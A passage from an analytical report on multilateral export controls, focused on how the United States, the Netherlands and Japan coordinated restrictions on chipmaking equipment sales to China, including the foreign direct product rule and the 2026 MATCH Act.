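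The institute also supports closer coordination among like-minded suppliers, including the United States, Japan, South Korea, Britain, Australia, Canada and EU states. CSIS describes similar proposals for small groups modelled on the G7. The Australia Group offers some evidence for these proposals. Neither China nor Russia belongs to it, and the institute considers it technically more efficient than the other regimes. SIPRI notes that the group, the only one of the four regimes without Russia, strongly condemned Russia's actions after the invasion of Ukraine. But China and Russia can still supply many of the dual-use goods on the Australia Group's lists, so its members can agree quickly and still fail to keep those goods from a buyer.

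Groups for particular technologies could reduce this problem. A group for quantum computers would need only the few states that make them or their critical parts, and Russia would not qualify by making reactors or fighter aircraft. The American licence exception already works somewhat like this, since countries qualify for some technologies and not others. No country can block it, because it doesn't depend on a shared vote. But the Commerce Department must track which countries can make each item, and CSIS warns that it could leave out an important producer if its information is outdated.

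CSIS reports that European governments are also wary of a new group aimed openly at China, because it could damage their trade with Beijing, and want controls that do not mainly benefit American firms. Even a small group that agrees easily on technical details may therefore disagree about its target.

Ford would keep the nuclear, chemical and biological regimes largely as they are and add groups of like-minded states alongside Wassenaar and the missile regime. He argues that rivals that already have nuclear weapons still share an interest in stopping others from getting them, but have no such shared interest in advanced conventional arms, which they want to deny to each other. The distinction is useful, although China's sales to Pakistan show that a member may make an exception for an ally even in the nuclear field.

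### Large coalitions and enforcement

Research on economic sanctions gives another reason to be careful about adding members. Early statistical studies had found that sanctions succeeded less often when more countries cooperated. Daniel Drezner, an American political scientist, tested possible explanations in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (2000). He found that the main problem was keeping the coalition together after it formed. Without the support of an international organisation, governments tended to go back to trading with the target, and the sanctions could be less effective than if one country had acted alone.

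Navin Bapat and Clifton Morgan used a newer dataset in *Multilateral versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered* (2009) and found that multilateral sanctions succeeded more often than unilateral ones, contrary to the original pattern. Governments may also look for partners mainly in difficult cases, which would make large coalitions seem less effective than they are.

Sanctions are also an imperfect comparison for export controls, because they usually aim to change a government's behaviour and can succeed even if some trade continues. A denial group tries to keep particular goods from a buyer, so one member that resumes sales can do more harm. Drezner's explanation may therefore fit export controls better than his original puzzle does. The regimes hold regular meetings and exchange notices, but they cannot punish a member that sells.

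Beck argued that a regime could have a large and varied membership if its rules let members veto one another's exports and identify violations, because it would then matter less why a state had joined. CoCom's members had such a veto over the most sensitive goods, but they were allies with a common adversary. Today's regimes could introduce one only with the consent of the members whose sales the others most want to stop.

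## Chipmaking equipment: how the Netherlands and Japan joined American controls

Making a chip takes more than a hundred pieces of equipment, and firms in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan make most of them. Governments that want to keep the best of these machines from China therefore need far fewer partners than Wassenaar's 42 members. But the United States cannot do this alone, because it has no significant maker of lithography machines and Japanese firms compete with American firms in several other steps.

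### The machines and who makes them

Chipmakers build a chip in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, a deposition tool coats the wafer with a thin film. Another machine spreads a light-sensitive chemical over the film, and a lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto the chemical. An etching tool cuts the pattern into the film, and a cleaning tool strips off the leftover chemical. Polishing tools flatten the surface before the next layer, and inspection tools detect defects.

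The table gives each country's share of world sales in 2024 for some of these steps, as calculated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

| Tools | Largest supplier | Second supplier | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Netherlands, 79% | Japan, 17% | 4% at most |
| Dry etching | United States, 59% | Japan, 29% | 11% |
| Deposition | United States, 61% | Japan, 15% | 7% |
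| Fabrication tools for advanced packaging | United States, 65% | Japan, 15% | 7% |

Five companies account for 80 to 85 percent of the whole chipmaking equipment market, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report on the House Select Committee on the CCP's 11-month investigation into equipment sales to China. ASML, in the Netherlands, makes lithography machines. Three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, together make tools for most of the other steps. Tokyo Electron, in Japan, competes with all three.

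The steps are complements because a chip factory (a "fab") needs all of them, but the suppliers within each step are substitutes. If only American firms stopped selling etching tools, Tokyo Electron could take many of the orders. In lithography, ASML's only significant competitors are Nikon and Canon of Japan, which are strongest in older types of machine.

ASML in turn depends on the German company Carl Zeiss SMT, its only supplier of lenses, mirrors and other critical optics. ASML said in its 2024 annual report that if Zeiss stopped supplying it, "we would effectively cease to be able to conduct our business".

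### Two kinds of ultraviolet light

The smallest feature a lithography machine can print in one exposure depends on the wavelength of its light:

smallest feature = k × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the machine's optics can focus. The factor k reflects the rest of the process, and 0.3 is close to its practical limit.

The more advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre). DUV immersion machines hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. With k at 0.3, they can print features of about 43 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres. Most have a numerical aperture of only 0.33, but with the same k they can print features of about 12 nanometres. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the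 machines work in a vacuum and focus the light with mirrors. Only ASML makes EUV machines, which sell for hundreds of millions of dollars each.

A fab without EUV can still print finer patterns by splitting one layer into several exposures, each slightly offset from the last. This takes longer and makes misalignment more likely. If a chip needed 30 extra exposures and each one ruined 1 percent of the remaining chips, only about 74 percent would survive.

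Chips that train and run AI systems perform enormous numbers of calculations at once, so their makers want to fit as many transistors as possible on each chip and have each transistor use as little power as possible. The industry calls each generation of chips a "node" and labels it with a size, such as 3 nanometres. Smaller numbers mean denser chips, although the numbers no longer correspond to any particular measurement. Chips at the 3-nanometre node have hundreds of billions of transistors.

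Chipmakers depend on EUV for advanced AI chips mainly because it is more economical than DUV. By 2023 SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, was producing 7-nanometre chips for Huawei without EUV. The House committee thinks ASML's best DUV immersion machines could reach 5 nanometres and in some cases 3, but with fewer usable chips from each wafer.

Output figures suggest this handicap is serious. The committee cites an American government assessment that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while American companies would deploy more than 14 million in the United States alone. Another estimate put Huawei's output that year at 800,000, falling to about 300,000 in 2026 because of a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, a separate component of AI chips, so lithography is not Huawei's only constraint.

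### The Dutch refusal of 2019

The first denial involved a single EUV machine that ASML was due to deliver to a Chinese customer. In 2018 the Trump administration began pressing the Dutch government to stop the delivery. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* (2020) describes lobbying by Mike Pompeo, the American secretary of state, and a classified intelligence report that White House officials shared with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte. Rutte visited the White House in July 2019. Around the same time, his government let ASML's export licence lapse.

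The EUV ban was a Dutch decision, although Fortune (2024) attributes it to American rules imposed in 2019. Van Gerven's *ASML forced to put Chinese EUV order on hold after US pressure* points out that the United States had no formal means of stopping the sale at the time. It could only persuade the Netherlands, which already had the legal power to block it.

Persuasion was enough partly because no other company made EUV machines, so the Dutch refusal could not send the order to a competitor. ASML lost one early sale while other chipmakers were waiting for the same product. The next American requests concerned machines that ASML was selling to China in large numbers, and tools that several other firms also made.

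### Washington moves first

In December 2020 the United States put SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive goods under American jurisdiction. Officials presumed denial only for equipment "uniquely required" for chips at 10 nanometres or below. Over the next four years, one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates, and the Commerce Department approved 110 and denied 22. Another applied for 66 and received 39. American firms were still equipping SMIC, though very likely not with the most advanced machines.

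On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration went much further, restricting exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, and barring Americans from supporting advanced Chinese fabs without a licence. It had consulted allies but acted without them. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* calls this "a major diplomatic gamble". If the Netherlands and Japan had refused to follow, American toolmakers, like supplier A in the earlier example, would have given up sales that a competitor such as Tokyo Electron could have picked up.

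Moving first also gave the United States an advantage. The Dutch and Japanese governments feared that foreign competitors would replace their firms in China, as Emily Benson of CSIS explained in The New York Times' *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing China's Access*. By October, those firms' main American competitors were already under restrictions, so the two governments had less reason to fear that Washington was asking them to give up the Chinese market to American companies.

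The White House first hoped to bring the Dutch in through its trade and technology council with the European Union, according to *US-Dutch 'deal' on export controls reeks of coercion* (van Gerven, 2023). That approach failed because EU states run their own export controls. On 27 January 2023, Dutch and Japanese officials came to Washington for talks led by Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser. The three countries reached an understanding that day, but Fortune (2023) reported that a White House spokesman would not confirm any deal on chip technology.

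None of the three governments published a text of their agreement. Mayer Brown (2023), a law firm, expected each ally to draft its own measures rather than copy the American ones. In July 2023, Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its control list. The Dutch rules covered ASML's three best deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, the NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i. By the start of 2024, the rules had ended sales of these machines to China. The United States added more equipment to its own list in October 2023.

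### How an American rule reaches a foreign machine

American export law normally covers goods that are in the United States or were made there. The foreign direct product rule extends it to goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools. In December 2024 the Commerce Department wrote two versions of the rule for chipmaking equipment, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). To find out whether a machine built outside the United States needs an American licence, its maker has to check four things:

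1. **The buyer.** One version of the rule applies to every buyer in China. The other applies only to organisations that have a special mark, "footnote 5", on the Entity List. Bureau of Industry and Security officials gave 16 entries this mark at the outset.
2. **The machine.** The China-wide version covers a short list of advanced tools. The version for marked buyers covers a longer list that includes less advanced ones.
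3. **The American connection.** A machine is covered if its maker used certain American technology or software directly, or if the plant that built it relies on major equipment derived from such technology. It is also covered if it contains a part from a plant of that kind.
4. **The exporter.** Exports from certain countries are exempt.

The rule covers so many machines mainly because of its clause about parts. Nearly every complex machine contains a chip, and the bureau presumes that every chip has passed through at least one American tool. A single chip anywhere in a machine is therefore a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before shipping. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS’s December 5, 2024, Chip Controls* calls this the "Just One IC Rule" (IC means integrated circuit).

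Suppose a firm in Malaysia uses Malaysian engineers and its own designs to build an advanced etching machine for a customer in Shanghai. The machine's controller contains a chip from a Taiwanese fab that uses a deposition tool from California. Because of that tool, the rule requires the Malaysian firm to get the US government's permission to export the machine.

The bureau closed another loophole at the same time. American law usually disregards American parts that make up only a small share of a foreign product's value, but the permitted share is now zero for American chips in the machines on these lists.

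One provision resembles the older law on foreign availability. When a marked buyer could get a machine that does the same job but is not covered by the rule, officials generally review the licence application case by case instead of presuming denial. If a Japanese firm can still sell such a machine, a competitor subject to the American rule can argue that it should be allowed to sell one too.

### The threat and the exemption

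Before the talks of January 2023, the United States had already used a rule of this kind against Huawei in 2020 and added others in October 2022. Van Gerven, drawing on reporting by Politico, describes the possibility of unilateral measures as "dangling over the talks" and concludes that the Netherlands had little choice.

A threat like this changes the Dutch government's options. Suppose it values unrestricted sales at 10, its own controls at 7, and American control of ASML's exports at 4. Without a threat, it would leave sales unrestricted. If it thinks the United States will act with probability p, leaving sales unrestricted is worth only 10 − 6p on average, so it does better to impose its own controls once p exceeds one half.

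The same reasoning suggests that the allies stopped partway because each further concession requires a more believable threat. Suppose that matching every American restriction is worth only 5 to the Dutch, while keeping their present controls is worth 7 − 3p, where p is the chance that Washington still overrides them. The Dutch would then match fully only if they put that chance above two thirds.

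In December 2024 the United States made the threat less believable by exempting 33 countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* (2024) lists them, including the Netherlands, Japan and Germany. The bureau said it exempted these countries because their governments belong to the multilateral regimes and have the authority to control the important machines themselves. An unlisted country, such as South Korea, can escape the China-wide rule by adopting equivalent controls.

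The exemption spared the Dutch and Japanese governments from accepting an American veto over their exports. But it covers both countries by name, whether or not they match every American rule, so they did not have to tighten their controls further to keep it. Washington could withdraw the exemption, but that would cause a dispute with the two governments whose help it needs most.

The House committee notes that the new rules apply to tools made in South Korea, Malaysia and Israel, including those made by subsidiaries of Dutch and Japanese companies. A Japanese toolmaker may therefore need an American licence for a machine it ships from Malaysia, but not for the same machine shipped from Japan.

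### What Dutch and Japanese firms may still sell

The three governments agree most closely on the most advanced equipment. The United States bars exports of more than three dozen types of tool to all of China, and the Netherlands and Japan have similar China-wide controls. The governments differ more over which customers to refuse and whether to allow repairs to machines already sold. The table summarises their positions as the House committee described them in October 2025.

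| Sale | American firms | Dutch and Japanese firms |
|---|---|---|
| The most advanced tools, to anyone in China | Barred without a licence | Barred without a licence, under national rules |
| Other tools, to Chinese firms on the Entity List | Need a licence | Free in most cases, with controls on some tools and customers |
| Other tools, to unlisted Chinese firms | Free in most cases | Free in most cases |
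| Servicing machines in advanced Chinese fabs | Need a licence | No comparable general ban |

Many of these "other tools" can also help make advanced chips. ASML's NXT:1980i, an older immersion machine, suits 28-nanometre production but can also make chips at 7 nanometres. The United States restricted its sale only when the buyer was one of certain advanced fabs. In September 2024 the Dutch government took over licensing it from Washington, but a year later the committee found that other Chinese fabs could still buy it.

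Chinese buyers adjusted quickly. Their orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while orders for the 2050i and 2100i fell to zero. China's share of the lithography machines that ASML sold, counted in units, rose in every category:

| Type of machine | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV immersion | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| DUV without immersion ("dry") | 36% | 52% | 64% |
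| All lithography | 29% | 44% | 59% |

The committee counted sales to Chinese firms that were on one of three American restriction lists at the time of sale. In 2024 ASML sold them $2.98 billion of equipment and Tokyo Electron sold them $1.23 billion. The three American firms together sold them $786 million, down 56 percent from about $1.8 billion in 2022. Over the same period, combined Dutch and Japanese sales more than tripled, so total sales to restricted firms rose from less than $3.2 billion to about $5 billion.

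Some of that increase comes from changes to the lists. For example, Washington restricted the large memory-chip maker YMTC in December 2022, so sales to it counted only from then on. But the same change should have raised the American total, which fell, so the list changes don't explain the difference between the American and foreign firms.

No American company makes a lithography machine that competes with ASML's, so ASML did not necessarily take business from American firms, and a Dutch refusal to export the machine would have denied it to China outright. Tokyo Electron is the better example of undercutting, because it sells many of the same tools as Applied Materials and Lam.

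The American record also looks less strict under the committee's second count, which included every customer on the lists by February 2025, even those not yet listed when they bought the equipment. By that count, two of the American firms earned 20 percent of their worldwide revenue from these customers in 2024, and ASML and Tokyo Electron together earned 19 percent.

Lam's sales are an example of how this could happen. Between 2023 and 2024, its sales to firms already on the lists fell by about $900 million, while its sales to firms that Washington listed later rose by about $2 billion. The committee suspects that the newer firms were taking over the work of the restricted ones. If so, a control that names particular customers can be bypassed even when the seller obeys it, and full Dutch and Japanese alignment with the American lists would not prevent this.

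### Repairing machines already in China

A ban on servicing would affect machines that Chinese fabs already own, which a ban on new sales does not, because fabs rely on toolmakers for spare parts, adjustments and repairs. American toolmakers have needed a licence to service equipment in advanced Chinese fabs since October 2022. In April 2024, the Biden administration was urging the Dutch to stop servicing certain sensitive machines that Chinese companies had bought before the Dutch controls took effect, according to Fortune.

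ASML still services machines in China and has a repair centre in Beijing, which news reports say is undergoing major upgrades. In 2023 and 2024 it also applied for American licences to send items to SwaySure and SiEn, two Chinese firms that Washington later restricted. The applications named ASML's own Chinese repair subsidiaries. None of the applications that the House committee examined had succeeded. But ASML needs American permission only for goods under American jurisdiction, and most of its shipments leave from the Netherlands.

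Refusing to service machines would probably do the most damage in lithography, where no one else has ASML's parts and expertise. It could also reduce the supplier's future sales, because a customer who loses support for a machine it has already bought may hesitate to buy another, even of a type that remains legal. The committee suggested that Washington could make exceptions, licensing servicing where a machine such as a lithography tool needs it to protect the controlled equipment.

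### How much the toolmakers earn from China

The five toolmakers' combined revenue from China rose from about $23 billion in 2022 to $38 billion in 2024, or from 25 to 39 percent of their worldwide sales. The committee's announcement of its findings, *New Investigation Reveals U.S. and Allied Companies Boosted the CCP's Semiconductor Industry* (2025), gives China's share of each company's 2024 sales: 44 percent at Tokyo Electron, 42 at Lam, 41 at KLA, and 36 at both ASML and Applied Materials.

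American firms depended on China about as much as Dutch and Japanese firms did, so these shares are poor evidence that the Dutch and Japanese firms gained from looser rules. Lam's Chinese share rose from roughly a quarter in 2023 to 42 percent a year later, even though American controls were the strictest of the three countries'. All five firms were selling to a country that was building fabs quickly and stocking up on machines just below the thresholds. The benefit of looser rules is clearer in sales to restricted firms, which made up 9 percent of revenue at ASML and Tokyo Electron in 2024 and 1.5 percent at the American firms.

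China's share of ASML's sales has since fallen. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* puts it at 27 percent of revenue in 2025. *Dutch government pushes back on US MATCH Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives nearly a third, perhaps because one figure includes servicing income and the other counts only machines. ASML expects about 20 percent in 2026, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

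Buyers in China spent $49.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2025, almost exactly as much as in 2024, according to SEAJ (2026), the Japanese equipment makers' association. China's share of the world total fell from 42 to 37 percent because spending rose elsewhere, including by 90 percent in Taiwan and 26 percent in South Korea.

That growth should reduce what the toolmakers lose by refusing to sell to China. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, once argued that if China were shut out, chipmakers would build the same fabs elsewhere after perhaps "a temporary hiccup". KLA's chief executive made a similar point. If they are right, the long-term loss is much smaller than China's current share of sales suggests, at least while demand elsewhere is strong. But this holds only if the suppliers refuse together, since a firm that refused alone would still have to compete for the new orders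 in Taiwan.

### Pressure since 2024

American pressure on the allies continued after the change of president. In January 2025 the Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, expected Donald Trump to push as hard over ASML as Joe Biden had. He described the Netherlands and the United States as "aligned" on China, according to Bloomberg's *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says* (2025).

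American policy then became harder to predict. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company that a listed firm owns by half or more, which would have made it harder for Chinese chipmakers to buy through subsidiaries. CSIS reports that American pressure connected with the rule helped push the Dutch government into taking control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip company in the Netherlands. China retaliated, and the shortage of Nexperia's simple chips shut down Honda factories in Mexico. The Dutch had drawn this retaliation by following an American policy that Washington later paused under Chinese pressure over rare earths.

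The United States continued to enforce its controls on its own firms. In February 2026, Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million over unlicensed exports to China, which Scowcroft ranks as the second-largest settlement in the bureau's history. American firms therefore break the stricter rules too, but a penalty that large gives them a reason to stop.

In June 2026 doubts arose about even the oldest restriction, which keeps EUV machines out of China. Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, told ASML executives that Washington believed one could be operating there. ASML denied it (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). EUV machines should be among the easiest controlled items to track, because ASML makes all of them and has to keep them running. If allies can disagree about the location of one EUV machine, they will find it much harder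 to agree on where hundreds of ordinary DUV machines have gone.

By November 2026 the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, had told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" over the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress that would compel allies to match American controls (Quell 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

### Whether three suppliers make a regime

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan only partly fit the definition of an export control regime. They roughly agree on a list of the most advanced machines, but not on which customers to refuse or how to handle servicing. They have no published charter or common list, no secretariat, no admission procedure and no known rule against undercutting one another's refusals.

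One clear benefit of this loose arrangement is that Russia and other countries that make no relevant equipment have no vote. But each government has to change its own rules. Chinese buyers need only a few months to order the next most advanced machine, and in 2024 the House committee's leaders warned the Dutch and Japanese that controls would lose much of their effect if each update took a year or more.

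CSIS thinks Dutch and Japanese law makes faster progress unlikely. Both governments controlled goods that Wassenaar does not cover in 2023, so CSIS goes too far when it writes that neither can. Its argument that a wider ban on DUV machines would need slow and unpopular legislation in both countries is more convincing. CSIS also points out that many of the American officials who negotiated the earlier arrangements have left.

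The closest thing this arrangement has to a membership list is the list of countries that qualify for the American licence exception of September 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Updated License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* records that the Commerce Department added Denmark, Finland and Japan for some items later that month by posting a new table on its website. The American government alone decides whether a country's rules are good enough to qualify, and it can also remove a country from the list.

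Germany was not part of the January 2023 understanding, although ASML cannot build a machine without Zeiss's optics. This matters little for now, because when the Dutch refuse to export a machine to China, they also keep its optics out. It would matter if a Chinese toolmaker tried to buy German optics for its own machine. Chinese firms lack optics of Zeiss's quality, which are the part they need most. Germany is a capable supplier of that part, but a group limited to makers of complete machines would leave it out.

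South Korea has less control over the equipment market, but its position is more complicated because it is home to both toolmakers and major customers. Its toolmakers compete in some steps, such as stripping leftover chemicals from wafers. Its two big memory-chip makers, Samsung and SK Hynix, run fabs in China that need foreign equipment. Both groups would give Seoul reasons to resist strict controls if it joined. So far, Washington has relied mainly on the foreign direct product rule, which applies to Korean machines whether or not Seoul agrees.

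## The American attempt to compel matching controls: the MATCH Act

On 2 April 2026, Michael Baumgartner, a Republican congressman from Washington state, introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bill to make other countries match American controls on chipmaking equipment. Ten members from both parties joined him. Senators from both parties sponsored a Senate version, according to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*.

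The foreign direct product rule already gives American officials most of the powers the bill describes, but in 2024 they exempted the Netherlands, Japan and 31 other countries. The bill would require them to use such powers against any supplier that had not matched American controls by a deadline.

### From a list to a deadline

The original text, the US House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), would have officials do the following:

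1. Within 60 days of the bill becoming law, list the choke-point equipment and the Chinese factories that the controls should cover.
2. From the day it becomes law, negotiate with every "allied supplier country". Officials would ask each government to refuse the listed equipment to all of China, and to refuse any supplies or servicing to the listed factories.
3. At 90 days, brief Congress on the talks, name the countries that have not agreed and assess what incentives might persuade them.
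4. At 150 days, certify that all the countries have matching controls, or give Congress a list of those that do not.
5. Extend American controls to the exports of every country on that list.

An "allied supplier country" is any country that makes listed equipment and is not a "country of concern" such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. It does not have to be an ally, apply to join or agree to anything, and it gets no vote. Listed equipment can include components as well as whole machines, so Germany would probably count because of Zeiss's optics. This definition comes closer to describing a capable supplier than the membership criteria of any existing regime.

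Baumgartner's later version, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), describes several ways to carry out the last step. Officials could claim jurisdiction over the finished machine, restrict what foreign firms do with American components, or withdraw the existing exemptions. Components may give Washington its strongest leverage over ASML, whose subsidiary Cymer makes light sources in San Diego for deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. The United States can block the export of those light sources without claiming authority over machines exported from the Netherlands. But a Japanese company also makes such light sources, so Washington would still want Japan's help.

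If a country later adopted matching controls, officials could lift the American ones, but they would have to reimpose them within 60 days of finding that the country had weakened its rules. The Wassenaar Arrangement has no similar provision, which is why Russia remained a member after withdrawing its promise about supplying arms to Iran.

Both texts call for officials to assess incentives, but neither provides any. In return for matching controls, neutral countries got faster American licences in the 1980s, and Russia got satellite launches in the 1990s. A country that matched controls under the MATCH Act would mainly avoid a penalty.

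### The test for a choke point

A tool counts as a choke point only if no country of concern produces it "in high volume and with capabilities comparable to" the global market leader's product. Volume and capability are K and q in the replacement formula. They also correspond to two of the criteria in the older American test for foreign availability, so the bill's definition of what to control includes a form of that test.

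The MATCH Act would require officials to decide whether a substitute exists when they draw up the list, whereas the older rule leaves it to the exporter to show that there is one.

If a Chinese fab can buy a comparable etching tool from Japan, that is a reason to drop the American control under the older rule, but a reason to extend the control to Japan under the bill.

The standard is hard for a Chinese tool to meet because the tool has to match the market leader's product, not just be usable. If a Chinese machine worked half as fast as ASML's, a fab could buy two, but the ASML machine would probably remain a choke point under the bill. The older rule also measures supply against China's military needs, which a small number of machines might meet. The new test could therefore keep a control in place long after Chinese buyers had found a usable alternative.

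As introduced, the bill made the comparison "as of the date of the enactment", so a tool would have stayed on the list even if Chinese firms later caught up. The substitute drops that date and requires a yearly review, which would let officials remove a tool. Both versions put some equipment on the list from the start, so the comparison would mostly affect what officials added later.

The bill also restricts the factories of all Chinese toolmakers, whatever they make. The aim is to deny foreign parts to the firms most likely to produce a substitute, which would lower the growth rate, g, in the formula.

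### 150 days or 240

The substitute is dated 20 April, less than three weeks after Baumgartner introduced the bill. It gives other governments more time and officials more discretion.

| Provision | Introduced bill | House substitute |
|---|---|---|
| List of equipment and factories | 60 days | 90 days |
| Account of talks and incentives | Briefing at 90 days | Report at 120 days |
| Deadline for matching controls | 150 days | 240 days |
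| One-time extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Licence applications | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| DUV immersion lithography | Names all such machines | Refers to entries in the American control list |
| Chinese firms named as warranting controls | 15 | None |

If the president signed the law on 31 December 2026, the 150-day deadline would fall on 30 May 2027 and the 240-day deadline on 28 August. Japan took about nine months to add its own equipment controls after the American rules of October 2022. By that standard, 150 days is unrealistic and 240 is tight. But a longer deadline also gives Chinese buyers more time to stockpile, and the extension rules in both texts reflect that risk.

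The substitute also includes a clause meant to keep American toolmakers out of supplier A's position in the earlier example. It states that nothing in the substitute directs officials to adopt unilateral controls that allies do not match in practice.

The softer approach seems to have advanced. In November, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) still gave the deadline as 150 days, citing the Senate sponsors. But on 8 December House Republicans put a version into the annual defence bill that was weaker than the original, according to Chris McGuire, a former White House official quoted in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). McGuire said it would still require a ban on using American technology in several advanced tools that China can now buy. It is unclear from his description whether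 the 240 days survived.

### What the sponsors want

Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican sponsor, called the present controls a "patchwork of entity-based restrictions" that Beijing bypasses through front companies (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026). Another sponsor, Rich McCormick, cited the need to close gaps and make sure that allies stand with the United States (Office of Congressman Baumgartner, *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*).

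Lam's growing sales to Chinese firms that Washington had not yet listed support the complaint about controls on named companies. The bill would address that gap by applying controls to all of China, for both American and foreign firms.

Ricketts also argued that the present rules put "American companies last", because allied governments restrict their firms less. This is a fair complaint about Tokyo Electron, which competes with American firms. ASML has no American rival in lithography, so the sponsors have to rely on the security argument in its case.

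ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* expects the bill's limits on servicing to have the largest effect.

The sponsors could also use the logic of supplier groups to argue for a common deadline. If only one of the two countries stopped selling older lithography machines, the other's manufacturer, ASML in the Netherlands or Nikon in Japan, could take some of the orders. A common deadline would assure each government that the other's firms would not profit from its restraint.

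### Sovereignty, revenue and Chinese substitutes

The Dutch government objects most strongly to the bill's extraterritorial reach. A foreign ministry spokesperson said that each country should set its own export rules and that extraterritorial measures were "unacceptable between partners". Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said controls should be "agreed, not imposed", according to a Politico report cited in Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026).

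Šefčovič added that European controls were effective and that there was "no leakage", but his own Commission's 2024 white paper described gaps between EU states' controls. The sponsors mainly complain about sales that Dutch and Japanese rules allow, rather than about leakage.

Estimates of ASML's losses vary. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of sales are at risk. Darroch's *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (2026) reports that JP Morgan cut its forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent. ASML expects about twice that share of its 2026 sales to come from China, so the bank seems to assume that ASML would keep some Chinese business or replace part of it with sales to other customers.

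ASML also warns that the bill would backfire. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that limiting sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster. The Dutch parliament made a similar point in a letter to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

The warning is plausible, but ASML has an interest in making it. If Dassen is right, controls that the Netherlands adopted freely would speed up Chinese substitution just as much. His argument is about whether to refuse these sales at all, while the Dutch government's main argument is about who should decide.

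Japan would face the same deadline as the Netherlands. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) names Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron as companies the bill could affect. China accounted for a larger share of Tokyo Electron's 2024 sales than of ASML's, so Japan has at least as much reason to worry about revenue. Japan also has more to gain from a common rule than the Netherlands does, because its toolmakers compete with American firms that would have to refuse the same orders.

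### Lobbying and the threat of countermeasures

The Dutch had been lobbying for months by the time the bill began to move faster. In June cabinet members visited Washington for the second time in a short period, and NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) described the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, as irritated after the talks. That month the Netherlands also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group coordinating supply chains for chips and AI. Darroch writes that the government hoped joining would convince Congress that it was a reliable partner and that ASML needed no further restrictions, but the bill still went ahead.

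On 26 November Sjoerdsma told the Dutch parliament that the bill went "far, far too far" and could leave ASML unable to do any business in China, Quell reports. He was working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop it. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a Reuters report that if the bill passed, the Dutch would ask Washington not to enforce it and would consider countermeasures with the EU.

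Four days later Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers. Several ministers raised the bill with the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined by video. Germany has its own stake because two German companies, Zeiss and the laser maker Trumpf, supply ASML. In early December the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced a direct appeal to Congress, as The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reports.

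The earlier model of American threats helps explain these tactics. There, matching every American restriction was worth 5 to the Dutch government, and keeping its present controls was worth 7 − 3p, where p is the chance that Washington overrides them. A law that officials must carry out might raise p to 0.9. Keeping the present controls would then be worth 4.3, so the Dutch would do better to match. If they could persuade Washington to enforce the law weakly and bring p down to 0.5, keeping the present controls would be worth 5.5, more than matching.

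Public pressure may also make it harder for a government to give in. The Dutch accepted controls in 2023 after private talks, and Sweden limited its Cold War exports on condition that nobody announced it. But Sjoerdsma has said that the Netherlands "cannot accept this law coming into effect". If lost standing at home reduced his government's payoff from matching under an open threat by 1, matching would be worth only 4, no better than a certain US override of Dutch controls. The government might then prefer to let the United States impose the rules and take the blame.

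### The Soviet pipeline dispute of 1982

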